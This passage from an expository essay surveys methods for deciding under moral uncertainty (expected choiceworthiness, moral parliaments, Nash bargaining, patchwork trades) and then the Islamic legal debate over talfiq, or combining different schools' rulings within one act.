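This result depends on the exchange rate between the two theories. Multiplying all of Kagan's numbers by ten does not change his ranking of the options or the ratios between their scores. But the expected scores become 55 for saving the giraffes, 54 for blocking neither shaft and 35 for saving the canaries, so the rescuer should now save the giraffes. Critics say that nothing in moral theories settles the right rate, especially when one theory sets absolute prohibitions and the other compares amounts of welfare.

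MacAskill and colleagues reply that at least some theories may share a common scale. Where they don't, one can impose a scale that gives every theory equal influence. A simple method scores each theory's worst available option as 0 and its best as 1. Blocking neither shaft then scores 0.9, and saving either group of animals scores 0.75. A more elaborate method gives every theory's scores the same variance.

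One weakness of imposed scales is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe a grant-maker torn between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. Three of the applications are for cash transfers to poor communities, leaflets promoting veganism, and eradicating a disease that mostly affects people. They score 10, 20 and 15 on the all-species view, and 10, 0 and 9 on the humans-only view. If the grant-maker gives both views equal credence and rescales each view's scores to run from 0 to 1, eradication wins with 0.70, against 0.50 for each of the others.

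A fourth applicant proposes injecting rats with random chemicals to study migraine, which scores −50 on the all-species theory and 0 on the other. Both theories rank this project below eradication, but including it stretches the all-species scale so far that the first three projects score almost the same on it, and cash transfers now win by 0.93 to 0.91. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose setting the scale only after excluding any option that is worse than some single alternative on every theory.

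The other major objection is *fanaticism*, in which a theory with a tiny credence controls the decision because the stakes are enormous under that theory. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, a woman is almost sure that insects can't suffer. But about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, so even her very small doubt leads her to devote nearly all her time and money to their welfare. An imposed scale reduces this effect by limiting each theory's influence. Some defenders of the procedure accept the conclusion instead, and they can cite Nick Beckstead's result that every way of handling uncertainty is reckless in this sense, refuses even vast gains to avoid a minute loss of probability, or ranks options inconsistently from one choice to the next.

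### The moral parliament

Bostrom (2009) proposed a different way to share power among theories, which he had worked on with Toby Ord. He called it a metaphor and admitted that it left much undecided. Newberry and Ord later developed it in more detail. The decision maker imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates negotiate, trade votes and propose new options, and then each votes for one option.

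The delegates negotiate in the belief that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes, but the option with the most votes actually wins. The belief gives the majority a reason to offer something to even a small minority, since that minority might win the lottery. If the delegates expected an ordinary vote, a theory with 51% of them could ignore the rest. Not holding the lottery removes the risk of drawing an option with one supporter. Members of a real parliament would soon notice the deception, but the delegates here are imaginary, so they can be assumed not to know.

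Newberry and Ord apply this to Kira, who is choosing among pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a theory that counts only human welfare, 30% in one that also counts vertebrates, 10% in one that counts all animals, and 20% in an absolute rule against pork. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. Her favorite theory recommends the pie. The linguine is most likely to be permissible, at 50%. In the parliament, 60 of 100 delegates strongly oppose the pie and 10 strongly oppose the linguine, but none strongly oppose the curry, so Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on it. The curry isn't a composite, because two of the four theories permit it, though their combined credence is only 30%.

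They also argue that a parliament reaches compromises that maximizing expected choiceworthiness rules out. Suppose option A scores 1 and option B scores 0 on one theory, and the reverse on the other. An option that scores 0.4 on both cannot have the highest expected choiceworthiness, whatever the credences and the exchange rate.

Their own voting method wouldn't lead delegates to choose that option, though, if they care only about expected value. If the two sides have equal numbers of delegates, each expects 0.5 from a lottery between A and B, so both would turn down the compromise's 0.4. Whatever the split, the two sides' expected scores from the lottery add up to 1, but the compromise offers only 0.8 in total, so at least one side would lose by accepting it. For both sides to accept, delegates would have to dislike risk for its own sake.

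The main theoretical objection is that a parliament can contradict itself from one decision to the next. Suppose three theories each have a third of the delegates. The first ranks the options A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Newberry and Ord reply that the problem disappears if the parliament makes every decision of a lifetime in a single sitting, but they concede that nobody could work out what it would decide. They also think that, given Beckstead's result, avoiding fanaticism almost requires some inconsistency.

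### Bargaining

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the votes with a formula from economics, the Nash bargaining solution. It starts from a *disagreement point*, which is what happens if the parties reach no deal. For two theories with credences p₁ and p₂, it selects the option a that gives the largest value of

(u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂

where u₁(a) and u₂(a) are the option's values on the two theories, and d₁ and d₂ are the values of the disagreement point. The solution must leave neither theory worse off than disagreement would.

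If disagreement in the mineshaft case leads to a coin flip between saving the giraffes and saving the canaries, the flip has an expected value of 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Blocking neither shaft gives 18 and 9, which is better on both views. Saving the giraffes is worse than the flip on Singer's view, and saving the canaries is worse than the flip on Kagan's, so the solution is to block neither shaft. Multiplying Kagan's numbers by ten no longer changes the solution, because it multiplies every option's result by the same factor. The formula therefore needs no exchange rate between theories, and inflating a theory's stakes doesn't give it more influence.

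The obvious difficulty is choosing the disagreement point, which is what would happen if bargaining failed. Theories don't actually bargain, so there is no fact about this. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider using the worst available result for each theory, a lottery weighted by credence, or doing nothing. The choice can decide the outcome, and some disagreement points let even a theory with 1% credence determine the result.

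Kaczmarek and colleagues answer by treating the theories as traders in a market. Each theory gets a share of the decision maker's money in proportion to her credence in it, and when the theories disagree, each spends its share as it sees fit. A donor torn between deworming pills and soup kitchens would split her money, since neither theory has anything to offer the other.

Splitting the money works badly when the two causes cancel each other out. In another of their examples, the donor is equally torn between a theory that favors creating more happy people, and so recommends a fertility charity, and one that holds it is gravely wrong to create anyone, and so recommends a contraception charity. Giving half the money to each charity leaves the population unchanged, which is worth 0 on both theories. Each theory assigns 10 to spending everything on its own recommended charity and 3 to spending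 everything on malaria nets. The bargain between the theories is therefore to spend everything on nets, which are neither theory's first choice but score higher on both than splitting the money between the two first choices.

Decisions are harder when there are no resources to divide. Suppose someone has 10% credence in a theory that tells her to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others, and 90% in one that forbids it. There is nothing to trade, so a lottery weighted by credence leaves a 10% chance that she kills him. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive." Their alternative is to take the most likely result of the lottery, which here means not pushing him.

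Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise a subtler problem. If each extra dollar does the same amount of good, their formula is indifferent between splitting a donation equally and flipping a coin to decide which charity gets everything. They doubt that people who like to split their donations would be just as happy with the coin flip. The formula therefore doesn't capture whatever attracts people to a visible compromise. In 2019 they tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness. Kaczmarek and colleagues quote a milder verdict from the paper as published in 2024, that bargaining is neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

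### Trades on separate and linked issues

A bargain can also divide up the issues. Suppose there are two issues and two theories with equal credence. On Theory 1, winning issue 1 is worth 10 and winning issue 2 is worth 2. On Theory 2, these values are reversed. One way to be fair is to flip a coin and follow the winning theory on both issues. Another is to trade, following each theory on the issue where it has more at stake.

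The table compares the two when the issues are separate and when they are so closely linked that a decision adds no value on a theory unless both issues are settled as that theory recommends. Each pair of numbers gives the value on Theory 1, then on Theory 2.

| | Separate issues | Linked issues |
|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 decides both | 12, 0 | 12, 0 |
| Theory 2 decides both | 0, 12 | 0, 12 |
| Coin flip over the whole package (expected value) | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
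| Trade: each decides its main issue | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

In both columns, the trade is a patchwork verdict that takes the same parts from the same theories. It scores well above the coin flip under both theories when the issues are separate. When the issues are linked, the trade is worthless under both, and following either theory in full would be better under one theory and no worse under the other.

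Most real issues fall somewhere in between. If losing the minor issue destroys a fraction x of what a theory gains on its main one, the trade is worth 10 × (1 − x) to each side. It beats the coin flip only if x is below 40%. Judging a trade therefore requires knowing both what each source recommends on each issue and how much of a recommendation's value remains when the other issue is decided against that source. Muslim jurists who forbid talfiq within a single act treat the parts of that act as linked in this way.

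Delegates who consider whole packages would never agree to the linked trade. The danger comes from settling issues one at a time, and doing so can also miss a good trade when the issues are separate. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show this with the example of Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. She gives equal credence to utilitarianism, on which the donation matters far more, and commonsense morality, on which the killing does. If she bargains over both choices together, she lets the two die and gives the money to reduce extinction risk, so each choice follows the theory on which it matters more. If she bargains over them separately, no trade is possible, and under the formula she flips a coin for each.

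Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds and count it against bargaining, because any way of grouping decisions seems arbitrary. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness leads to the same trade even when applied to one issue at a time, provided the issues are separable and the theories share a scale. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a person should bargain over all the plans she is able to decide on now. Jenny can easily make both of her choices at once, though she couldn't plan the rest of her life now.

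### A patchwork built over time

Following a single theory at each moment can also produce a patchwork if credences change. Gustafsson, who had helped defend My Favourite Theory, gave it up for this reason. In his example, someone gives two theories equal credence but is about to read an argument that will favor one of them. Suppose the argument will raise her credence in that theory to 60%. She will then choose between going up, which is worth 5 according to the favored theory and 1 according to the other, and going down, which is worth 4 according to both.

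Under My Favourite Theory, she should go up regardless of which theory the argument favors. Before she reads the argument, there is a 60% chance that it will favor Theory 1 if Theory 1 is true, so the plan's expected value on that theory is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. The same holds for Theory 2. Always going down is worth 4 on either theory, so her plan is worse on both. Going down is in effect a trade across time, which loses 1 according to the favored theory and saves 3 according to the other.

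She could avoid the loss by fixing her plan in advance and sticking to it. Gustafsson rejects this because it means ignoring moral evidence that arrives later. He shows that the same problem affects the Borda count and methods that equalize variance. He argues that it affects every procedure that avoids comparing value between theories, unless the procedure lets options that are no longer available influence the choice. Newberry and Ord concede that a parliament that takes decisions one at a time can choose a sequence that is worse on every theory. The lack of an exchange rate between theories is therefore a problem for the rivals of expected choiceworthiness too.

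### When every theory prefers the other option

The *weak Pareto principle* requires that if every theory ranks one option above another, the combined ranking does too. Ordinary expected choiceworthiness always satisfies it, because every theory gives the preferred option a higher number and each theory's weight is the same for both options. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) proves that a broad class of methods violates the principle once the weights can differ between options.

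They vary the weights because circumstances can make a theory's evaluation of one action less reliable than its evaluation of another. They imagine a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. The robot can reach only one of two rooms. The left room holds insulin that many diabetics may need, and the right holds an unconscious patient.

The robot has 60% credence in act utilitarianism, on which the value of every action depends on its consequences, and 40% in two-level utilitarianism, on which an agent follows established rules where they exist and otherwise calculates consequences. Two-level utilitarianism has a rule about saving lives that covers the patient, but no rule that covers the insulin. The robot's computer is too weak to forecast consequences well, so the method multiplies the credence behind any evaluation based on a forecast by 0.1, then rescales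 the credences for each room to add up to 1.

| | Left room: credence | Left room: value | Right room: credence | Right room: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.60 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.40 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted average | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Both theories rank the left room above the right, but the robot goes to the right room under this method. Both evaluations of the left room rest on forecasts, so they are penalized equally and the credences keep their original proportions. For the right room, only two-level utilitarianism avoids the penalty, so its higher score gets most of the weight in the average.

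The theorem assumes that if one theory's number for option a is higher than another theory's number for option b, then some set of weights ranks a above b. It also assumes that circumstances can turn the original credences into any set of weights. A violation can then arise when every theory prefers b, but one theory's number for a is higher than another's for b. By the first assumption, some weights rank a above b, and by the second, some circumstances produce those weights. Szabo and Modgil prove that expected choiceworthiness meets the first assumption, and that two simple ways of adjusting credences meet the second.

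They argue that the violation is acceptable because it is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within groups reverses in the pooled data. The standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, where men had the higher overall admission rate although women did as well or better in most departments. Women had applied more often to the departments that rejected most applicants. In the robot's case, the theories correspond to the departments and the shifting weights to the applications.

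The comparison explains the reversal but doesn't justify it. At Berkeley, the departmental figures were the better guide to how the university treated women, and the pooled figure was misleading. The robot's reversal also depends on where each theory's scale begins. Adding 3 to both of act utilitarianism's numbers doesn't change the theory's recommendations, yet it gives the left room 4 and the right room 3, and the reversal disappears. If the forecast about the insulin is unreliable, it would make more sense to lower the value that each theory gives to the left room. If that value fell below the right room's, the theories would no longer agree on the left room, and the robot could attend to the patient without overruling both.

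### Moral parliaments in software

The research group Rethink Priorities released a Moral Parliament Tool in 2024 that applies several of these procedures to charitable giving. The user divides the delegates among worldviews, each of which combines moral values with an attitude to risk, and sets assumptions about how well charitable projects promote those values. The tool then calculates how much each worldview values each project and divides a budget using the procedure the user selects. The options include My Favourite Theory, expected choiceworthiness, and forms of voting and bargaining. By running the same parliament under several procedures, the user can see how much a recommendation depends on the moral views and how much on the rule for combining them.

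Other researchers have built such procedures into agents that plan a series of actions. In a 2021 system by Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman, moral theories vote at each step from a limited budget. A theory that uses much of its budget on one decision has less influence on the next, so theories can trade influence across decisions over time. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) instead works back from each possible outcome to check whether the decision that led there was objectionable under some theory. An outcome counts against an action if it violates a theory, an alternative could have avoided the violation, and the action made such a violation more likely. The planner selects the course of action least likely to end in such an outcome. The test case is a diabetic who must decide whether to steal a neighbor's insulin.

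Language models could serve as the delegates in a moral parliament, with one model arguing for each theory and all of them voting in the belief that a lottery will decide the outcome. The delegates would need to judge complete packages of positions. A model that can state a theory's position on each issue may still misjudge what the theory implies about a combination of positions, and it could then agree to a trade that is worthless to both sides.

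## The debate in Islamic law over combining schools

When the schools of Islamic law disagree, a believer who can't judge the evidence faces an everyday form of moral uncertainty. Jurists have argued for centuries over whether she may combine the schools' rulings. A school, or madhhab, has rules for worship, family life and trade that its jurists have worked out over more than a thousand years. The four main Sunni schools are named after jurists of the eighth and ninth centuries: Abu Hanifa, Malik, al-Shafi'i and Ahmad ibn Hanbal.

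A *mujtahid* is a jurist qualified to derive rulings from the Quran, the Prophet's recorded words and deeds, and the other accepted sources. Everyone else, including many learned people, is a follower who must rely on a mujtahid's conclusions. In practice, a follower often asks a mufti, a jurist who gives legal opinions called fatwas.

Many jurists allow a Muslim to follow one school on one matter and another school on the next, and Jamaludin and Buang (2017), in *Analisis Pandangan Golongan yang Menyokong dan Menentang Penggunaan Talfīq dalam Perundangan Islam*, report that this is the preferred view. The dispute is about talfiq, which combines rulings from different schools within one matter to produce a result that no school accepts. The word comes from a verb for sewing pieces of cloth together, and Arabic speakers also use it for false stories made to look attractive.

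### A prayer that both schools reject

Muslims must perform ablution, a ritual washing, before they pray, and must repeat it if certain events break it. In the standard example of talfiq, a man performs his ablution, touches a woman who isn't a close relative, bleeds, and then prays without washing again. He follows the Hanafis on touch and the Shafi'is on bleeding.

| | Does the touch break ablution? | Does the bleeding break it? | Is the prayer valid? |
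|---|---|---|---|
| Hanafi school | No | Yes | No |
| Shafi'i school | Yes | No | No |
| The man's combination | No | No | Yes |

SeekersGuidance's *What Is Talfiq, and How Does One Determine an Act* takes the example from a manual by the Pakistani jurist Taqi Usmani. The man's answer is a patchwork verdict and, for these two schools, a rejected composite. The case has the same structure as that of the three judges, because the schools agree that the prayer is invalid but disagree about why.

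The questions about touch and bleeding don't seem to be linked the way British rules about lanes and roundabouts are. A Hanafi jurist who supposed that bleeding doesn't break ablution would have no obvious reason to change his mind about touch. So if the man makes a mistake, it isn't that the two rulings work badly together.

Adding a third school can also change the result. Malikis hold that touching a woman without desire doesn't break ablution, and Malik reportedly told the caliph Harun al-Rashid that cupping, a treatment that draws blood, doesn't break it either. If the man felt no desire, and washed and prayed as Malikis require, his prayer could be valid under Maliki rules, though it would meet them only by chance if he never consulted them.

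### Choosing a ruling and seeking leniency

*Takhayyur* means choosing a ruling from another school, or from a jurist outside the four schools, on a separate matter. For example, someone might pray as a Hanafi and sign a lease under Hanbali rules. Each of her acts can still meet all the conditions of at least one school.

*Tatabbu al-rukhas* means searching for the most lenient rulings, a practice that Jewish law also restricts in some cases. A person can do this without talfiq by picking out the easy or eccentric opinions of a single school. People can also use talfiq for reasons other than leniency. Jamaludin and Buang point out that someone may combine rulings because the evidence for each seems stronger, and end up with a stricter rule than their own school's.

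Many objections to talfiq are really objections to seeking leniency. The Hanbali jurist al-Saffarini, who died in 1774, argued that followers who were free to combine rulings would break many of the law's prohibitions. Jamaludin and Buang describe a modern version of this worry, in which "cyber muftis" run websites that let the public pick and combine fatwas. Language models' answers on Islamic law could raise the same worry. But a ban on choosing rulings for convenience would address most of it without banning talfiq, and most jurists who permit talfiq do forbid using it to seek leniency.

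### The claimed consensus

In Sunni legal theory, a consensus of qualified jurists is binding, so a proven consensus against talfiq would settle the question. The leading Shafi'i jurist Ibn Hajar al-Haytami (d. 1567) and the Hanafi jurist Ibn Abidin (d. 1836) both said that such a consensus existed.

The history in *19. ve 20. Yüzyıl Kahire’sinde Telfike Dair Yeni Arayışlar* (Ergin, 2023) makes the claim of a consensus against talfiq hard to believe. Three Hanafi jurists of al-Haytami's century, Ibn al-Shalabi, Ibn Nujaym and Amir Badshah, permitted talfiq, though a later opponent denied that Ibn Nujaym had done so. Another Hanafi, al-Tarsusi, had based fatwas on it two centuries earlier. The claim of consensus also spread by copying. Ibn al-Imad, who died in 1405, made it, and Ibn Qutlubugha, who died in 1474, repeated it in his book on Ibn al-Imad's authority. Ergin does find that most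 jurists, though not all, opposed talfiq in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries.

Some opponents have conceded this. According to Jamaludin and Buang, they now say that "consensus" meant the great majority, and that earlier writers ignored the dissenters because their arguments were so weak. The contemporary scholar al-Ruwayti, who permits talfiq, suggests that it meant only that both jurists whose views someone combines would reject the result. Both would reject the prayer in the ablution example, but that doesn't explain why their shared rejection should bind a follower when each rejects it for a reason the other thinks mistaken.

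### Asking each mufti about the entire act

Abd al-Ghani al-Nabulsi, a Hanafi jurist in Damascus who died in 1731, tried to explain this. In *What is the proof for the unlawfulness of talfiq?*, Rasheed summarizes his argument. If the man described his entire prayer to a Hanafi mufti and then to a Shafi'i one, neither could call it valid, because each would find that it breaks one of his school's conditions. If the man still treats it as valid, he is relying on his own judgment and has in effect invented a new school, which only a mujtahid is qualified to do. A mujtahid who reached the same rule by studying the evidence would be right to follow it.

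This applies the condition of whole-answer endorsement to a single act of worship. The man's combination might be correct, since the Hanafis could be right about touch and the Shafi'is about bleeding, but he lacks the authority to act on it. A follower may act only on a qualified jurist's ruling, and neither jurist has endorsed this prayer.

Amir Badshah had already tried to answer an objection of this kind by considering each omission separately. His example was a marriage without a dower (the husband's payment to his wife), which al-Shafi'i allows, and without witnesses, which Malik allows. Neither jurist annuls marriages among the other's followers for omitting what he himself requires, so Amir Badshah argued that a couple should be able to rely on both permissions.

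Opponents reply that each school recognizes the other's marriages only when the couple has met all the other school's conditions. Their argument is stronger, because accepting another school's complete practice doesn't commit a jurist to accepting a mixture of that practice with his own. As Ergin notes, neither Malik nor al-Shafi'i said that he would accept a couple who combined the two omissions.

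But in 1919 Muhammad Bakhit, who served as Grand Mufti of Egypt, issued a fatwa permitting talfiq. Asked about combining schools within a single ablution, he answered that it was permissible unless the result contradicted a consensus. A follower who relies on that fatwa has a qualified jurist's approval, although most jurists of earlier centuries would have said that Bakhit was wrong.

### When a third opinion is allowed

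Bakhit took his limit from a rule about new opinions. If earlier jurists split into two camps, many legal theorists let a later mujtahid propose a third view as long as it keeps whatever the camps had in common. For example, early Muslims disagreed about whether a dead man's grandfather inherits everything or shares with the dead man's brothers. Both camps gave the grandfather something, so no later jurist may give the whole estate to the brothers.

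Earlier jurists also disagreed about meat from an animal whose slaughterer hadn't said God's name. One camp always allowed it and the other never did. A later jurist may allow it when the slaughterer forgot and forbid it when the omission was deliberate, because this overturns no ruling that the two camps shared.

Bakhit applied the rule to a man who wipes only part of his head during ablution, as al-Shafi'i allows, then touches a woman without desire, as Malik allows, and prays. The prayer is valid, he said, because a third jurist could accept it, and Abu Hanifa in fact does. (Hanafis require wiping about a quarter of the head, so the man would need to wipe at least that much.)

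He also approved a marriage with neither a guardian for the bride nor witnesses. Ergin objects that this fails Bakhit's own test. The Malikis, Shafi'is and Hanbalis require a guardian, and Abu Hanifa doesn't but requires witnesses, so all four schools reject the marriage.

The marriage is also a worse composite than the prayer because its parts are probably linked. Guardians and witnesses both help prevent secret or exploitative unions, so a school that gives up one safeguard has more reason to keep the other. Al-Saffarini argued that talfiq of this kind would legalize fornication. Critics of his argument answer that jurists treat such a union as a doubtful contract rather than as fornication, but they accept that it is forbidden and that the couple deserves punishment.

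Al-Saffarini also cited a joke by the poet Abu Nuwas, who reasoned that wine must be lawful because Abu Hanifa allowed a fermented drink other than wine and al-Shafi'i gave that drink the same status as wine. The poet takes one premise from each jurist and reaches a conclusion that both reject. Supporters of talfiq reply that a poet's verse isn't a legal argument, and that they don't allow talfiq against a rule on which all jurists agree.

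### The case for permission

Supporters first point out that no text binds a layperson to one school. The Quran tells people who don't know something to ask those who do (21:7), but not to ask the same person every time. There is also no record of the Prophet's companions warning questioners against mixing one scholar's answers with another's.

Opponents answer that the verse tells people to ask scholars, not to combine what they say, and that no scholar is responsible for the combination. That is a fair reason not to attribute the combination to any scholar, but labeling it honestly would solve that problem without making the act invalid.

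The two sides also disagree about who has to prove their case. Al-Shurunbulali, a seventeenth-century Hanafi, said that anyone who declares talfiq permissible must produce evidence. Bakhit replied that jurists had agreed that laypeople may follow a mujtahid and had attached no condition about talfiq, so whoever adds one must justify it. The silence of early jurists is weak evidence for either side if the question hadn't yet come up. Jamaludin and Buang (2016) report in *Penggunaan Konsep Talfīq sebagai Salah Satu Kaedah Penyelesaian Hukum Syarak* that the historian Birgit Krawietz leans toward permitting talfiq but questions whether early Muslims really practiced it.

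Supporters of talfiq also cite stories about the founders. Ahmad ibn Hanbal believed that cupping breaks ablution. When someone asked whether he would pray behind a man who hadn't washed after being cupped, he replied by asking whether he should refuse to pray behind Malik. His reply shows respect for another school's complete practice, which opponents of talfiq can share.

A story about Abu Yusuf, Abu Hanifa's student, comes closer to talfiq. He followed Hanafi rules in bathing and in the rest of his life, but after one Friday prayer he learned that the pool he had washed in contained a dead mouse. Instead of repeating the prayer, he relied on the Medinan jurists' more lenient view about water. Opponents answer that Abu Yusuf was a mujtahid, so his conduct sets no precedent for followers.

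Supporters also appeal to ease, since the Quran says that God wants ease for believers and not hardship (2:185). The fourteenth-century jurist al-Shatibi answered this kind of argument by saying that every duty is a burden, so if hardship were enough to remove a rule, prayer, alms and pilgrimage would all disappear. His reply works only against an unlimited appeal to ease. The Maliki jurist Abd al-Qadir al-Shafshawani made a limited one, permitting talfiq only where people couldn't avoid it. He compared it to paying a man with part of the crop he guards, which Malikis normally forbid but allow if the farmer can find no other guard.

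Hasan al-Shatti, a nineteenth-century Hanbali in Damascus, defended talfiq on practical grounds. Ordinary people seldom know every condition of any school, and few pray in a way that completely satisfies a single one. Most combine schools without knowing it. If talfiq makes an act invalid, much of their worship is void and they owe years of repeated prayers. A rule meant to stop people from manipulating the law would then mainly burden those who combine schools unknowingly.

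### What counts as one act

Even jurists who forbid talfiq disagree about how much a person has to take from the same school. Ibn Ziyad, a Yemeni Shafi'i who died in 1568, confined the ban to a single case, such as one ablution. Al-Haytami extended it, holding that someone who follows a school in one matter must also follow it in later matters that depend on the first, for as long as the first matter's effects last.

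Rasheed illustrates the difference with a person whose ablution is valid only under Hanafi rules, because he has touched a woman since washing. Al-Haytami would require him to pray by Hanafi rules as well. Ibn Ziyad would let him pray as a Shafi'i, because ablution and prayer are separate matters.

The Mufti of Federal Territory's Office in Malaysia reports a fatwa by Ibn Ziyad about a man who wipes a small part of his head, which is enough for Shafi'is but not for Hanafis. He then prays facing the general direction of Mecca instead of the exact direction, which is enough for Hanafis but not for Shafi'is. Ibn Ziyad accepted the prayer even though the founders of both schools would have called it invalid. His limit therefore stops people from combining rulings on what he counts as the same case, but it doesn't guarantee that any school endorses the whole act.

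Al-Haytami's rule fits the way the schools reason, because every school makes the validity of a prayer depend on the ablution before it. But it is hard to decide how far the rule should extend. Ahmad al-Hilwani al-Khaliji, a nineteenth-century Egyptian Shafi'i who took al-Haytami's side, observed that divorce depends on marriage in the same way, since only a married couple can divorce. By that reasoning, the school a couple chose for their wedding might also govern their divorce decades later, and perhaps their inheritance.

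Ibn Ziyad's rule has the opposite difficulty. Touch and bleeding are different questions with different evidence, but he counts them as one case only because both affect the same ablution. Someone could just as easily count ablution and the direction of prayer as one case because both affect the same prayer.

Deciding what counts as one school raises a similar problem. Ibn Abidin held that combining an opinion of Abu Hanifa's with one of Abu Yusuf's isn't talfiq, because Abu Yusuf had worked from his teacher's principles. The reformer Rashid Rida replied that contradictory rulings can't both follow from the same principle. He said that if combining the two men's opinions counts as talfiq, then the whole Hanafi school is talfiq, since it is made up of the opinions of Abu Hanifa and his students.

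The two sides disagree less when someone changes schools to escape the consequences of an earlier choice. Muhammad al-Mahdi, a Hanafi who headed Cairo's al-Azhar mosque and university in the nineteenth century, considered the case of a man who had divorced his wife by declaring her forbidden to him. A Shafi'i mufti told the man that the divorce was revocable, and he acted on this advice. He later divorced her three times, so he couldn't remarry her until she had been married to someone else. He then wanted to adopt the Hanafi view that the first divorce had been irrevocable. On that view, the marriage was already over when he pronounced the later divorces, so they didn't count and he could marry her again.

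Al-Mahdi ruled that this was talfiq and refused. Ahmad al-Husayni, a Cairo lawyer who defended talfiq in 1905, also opposed reversals of this kind, because nobody could trust a contract if either party could cancel it by changing schools. But he saw nothing wrong with following one school in a first marriage and another in a second.

### Family codes drawn from several schools

According to Ergin, the debate from the sixteenth to the eighteenth century was mostly about individuals who combined rulings outside the courts. But people also combined rulings in court. MELA's *Pragmatism in Islamic law*, a review of a 2015 book by the historian Ahmed Fekry Ibrahim, describes Egyptian court records from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries in which people used both talfiq and lenient rulings from other schools in sales, property and marriage. Ibrahim concludes that modern reformers had real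 precedents, though they also broke with older methods.

The debate changed when Muslim states began to write legal codes. Ergin argues that many jurists came to accept talfiq in the late nineteenth century because it let them update the law without importing European codes. The Ottoman scholar Elmalılı Hamdi Yazır proposed combining two schools' rules on goods bought unseen. A buyer who had no description of the goods could cancel after seeing them, as Hanafis say. A buyer who had a description could cancel only if the goods didn't match it, as Malikis say. The combined rule draws on both schools, but each buyer falls under only one, so it is less open to al-Nabulsi's objection than the ablution example is.

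Egypt's Decree-Law No. 25 of 1929 went further by replacing, on several points, the preferred Hanafi opinion that Egyptian judges had been applying in family cases.

| Provision | Previous Hanafi rule | Main basis for the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Article 1: a divorce that a husband pronounces under coercion has no effect | It takes effect | The other three schools |
| Article 1: a divorce that he pronounces while drunk has no effect | It takes effect | Minority opinions within the schools |
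| Article 3: a divorce pronounced "three times" at once counts as one | It counts as three | Ibn Taymiyya and others, against the standard view of all four schools |
| Article 6: a wife can obtain a divorce from a judge if her husband harms her | Harm is not a ground | Maliki school |
| Article 12: she can obtain one if he stays away for a year without good reason | Absence is not a ground | Maliki school |

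Three al-Azhar scholars wrote a treatise against parts of the law. According to Ergin, who relies on Ibrahim's account, they complained that some articles involved talfiq and others went outside the four schools and relied on weak opinions. Article 3 fits the second complaint.

The complaint about talfiq is harder to assess, because taking each article from a different jurist is only takhayyur. A composite can still arise when several rules apply to the same couple. Hanafi law, which still governed marriage contracts, let an adult woman marry without a guardian. Suppose a woman did this and later obtained a divorce for harm under Article 6. Traditional Malikis would reject the marriage, and traditional Hanafis would reject the ground for the divorce, so neither school would accept both. On al-Hilwani's view this is talfiq, because the divorce depends on the marriage. On Ibn Ziyad's view the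 marriage and the divorce are separate matters, so there is no objection.

Combining schools is also easier to defend in a legal code than in private worship. Jurists have generally held that a judge's ruling settles a disputed question for the people in the case, even if they follow another school. And unlike someone choosing rules for his own convenience, a legislature has to apply the same rules to everyone.

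Later codes drew on an even wider range of jurists. Jamaludin and Buang's 2016 review cites the scholar Sa'd al-Anzi, who found that Arab states had also used the opinions of early jurists outside the four schools, such as Sufyan al-Thawri and al-Awza'i.

### The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's conditions

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of jurists attached to what is now the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, tried to set common limits at a meeting in Brunei in June 1993. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Exemption and its Ruling* (1993) allows people to follow a more lenient opinion from another school, but not merely because they want to. Its main conditions are:

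- The opinion must be one that the law recognizes, not an aberrant one.
- The person must need it to avoid a hardship, whether private or shared.
- The person must be capable of choosing, or rely on someone who is.
- It must not serve as a pretext for an unlawful goal or lead to a forbidden form of talfiq.
- The person must feel at ease about taking it.

The resolution calls for collective reasoning by competent scholars on matters that affect the public. This favors a code drafted by a panel of jurists over a combination that one person puts together.

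The resolution forbids only some kinds of talfiq: those that rest on mere desire or break the conditions for concessions, those that undo an act the person has already performed under one school's ruling in the same matter, and those that contradict a consensus or its implications. Al-Mahdi's divorced husband would fail on the second ground. Jamaludin and Buang reach a similar position in their 2017 study. They advise a follower in difficulty to switch completely to another school, with all its conditions, and to accept talfiq only if this doesn't help. Even then, they would leave the combining to qualified people and reserve it mainly for public needs such as finance, legislation and the pilgrimage.

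The resolution also forbids talfiq if it produces a complex result that no mujtahid has approved. This is stricter than Ibn Ziyad's rule, which lets a person combine two separate matters even if every jurist would reject the result. But it is more lenient than al-Nabulsi's argument, which depends only on the views of the muftis whose rulings the person combined. Under the resolution, approval by a mujtahid from any other school would be enough. The man who touched a woman without desire and then bled could pass this test if his ablution and prayer otherwise satisfied Maliki rules. The couple who married without a guardian or witnesses would fail it under all four schools.

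## Mixed rulings in Jewish law and in conflicts between state laws

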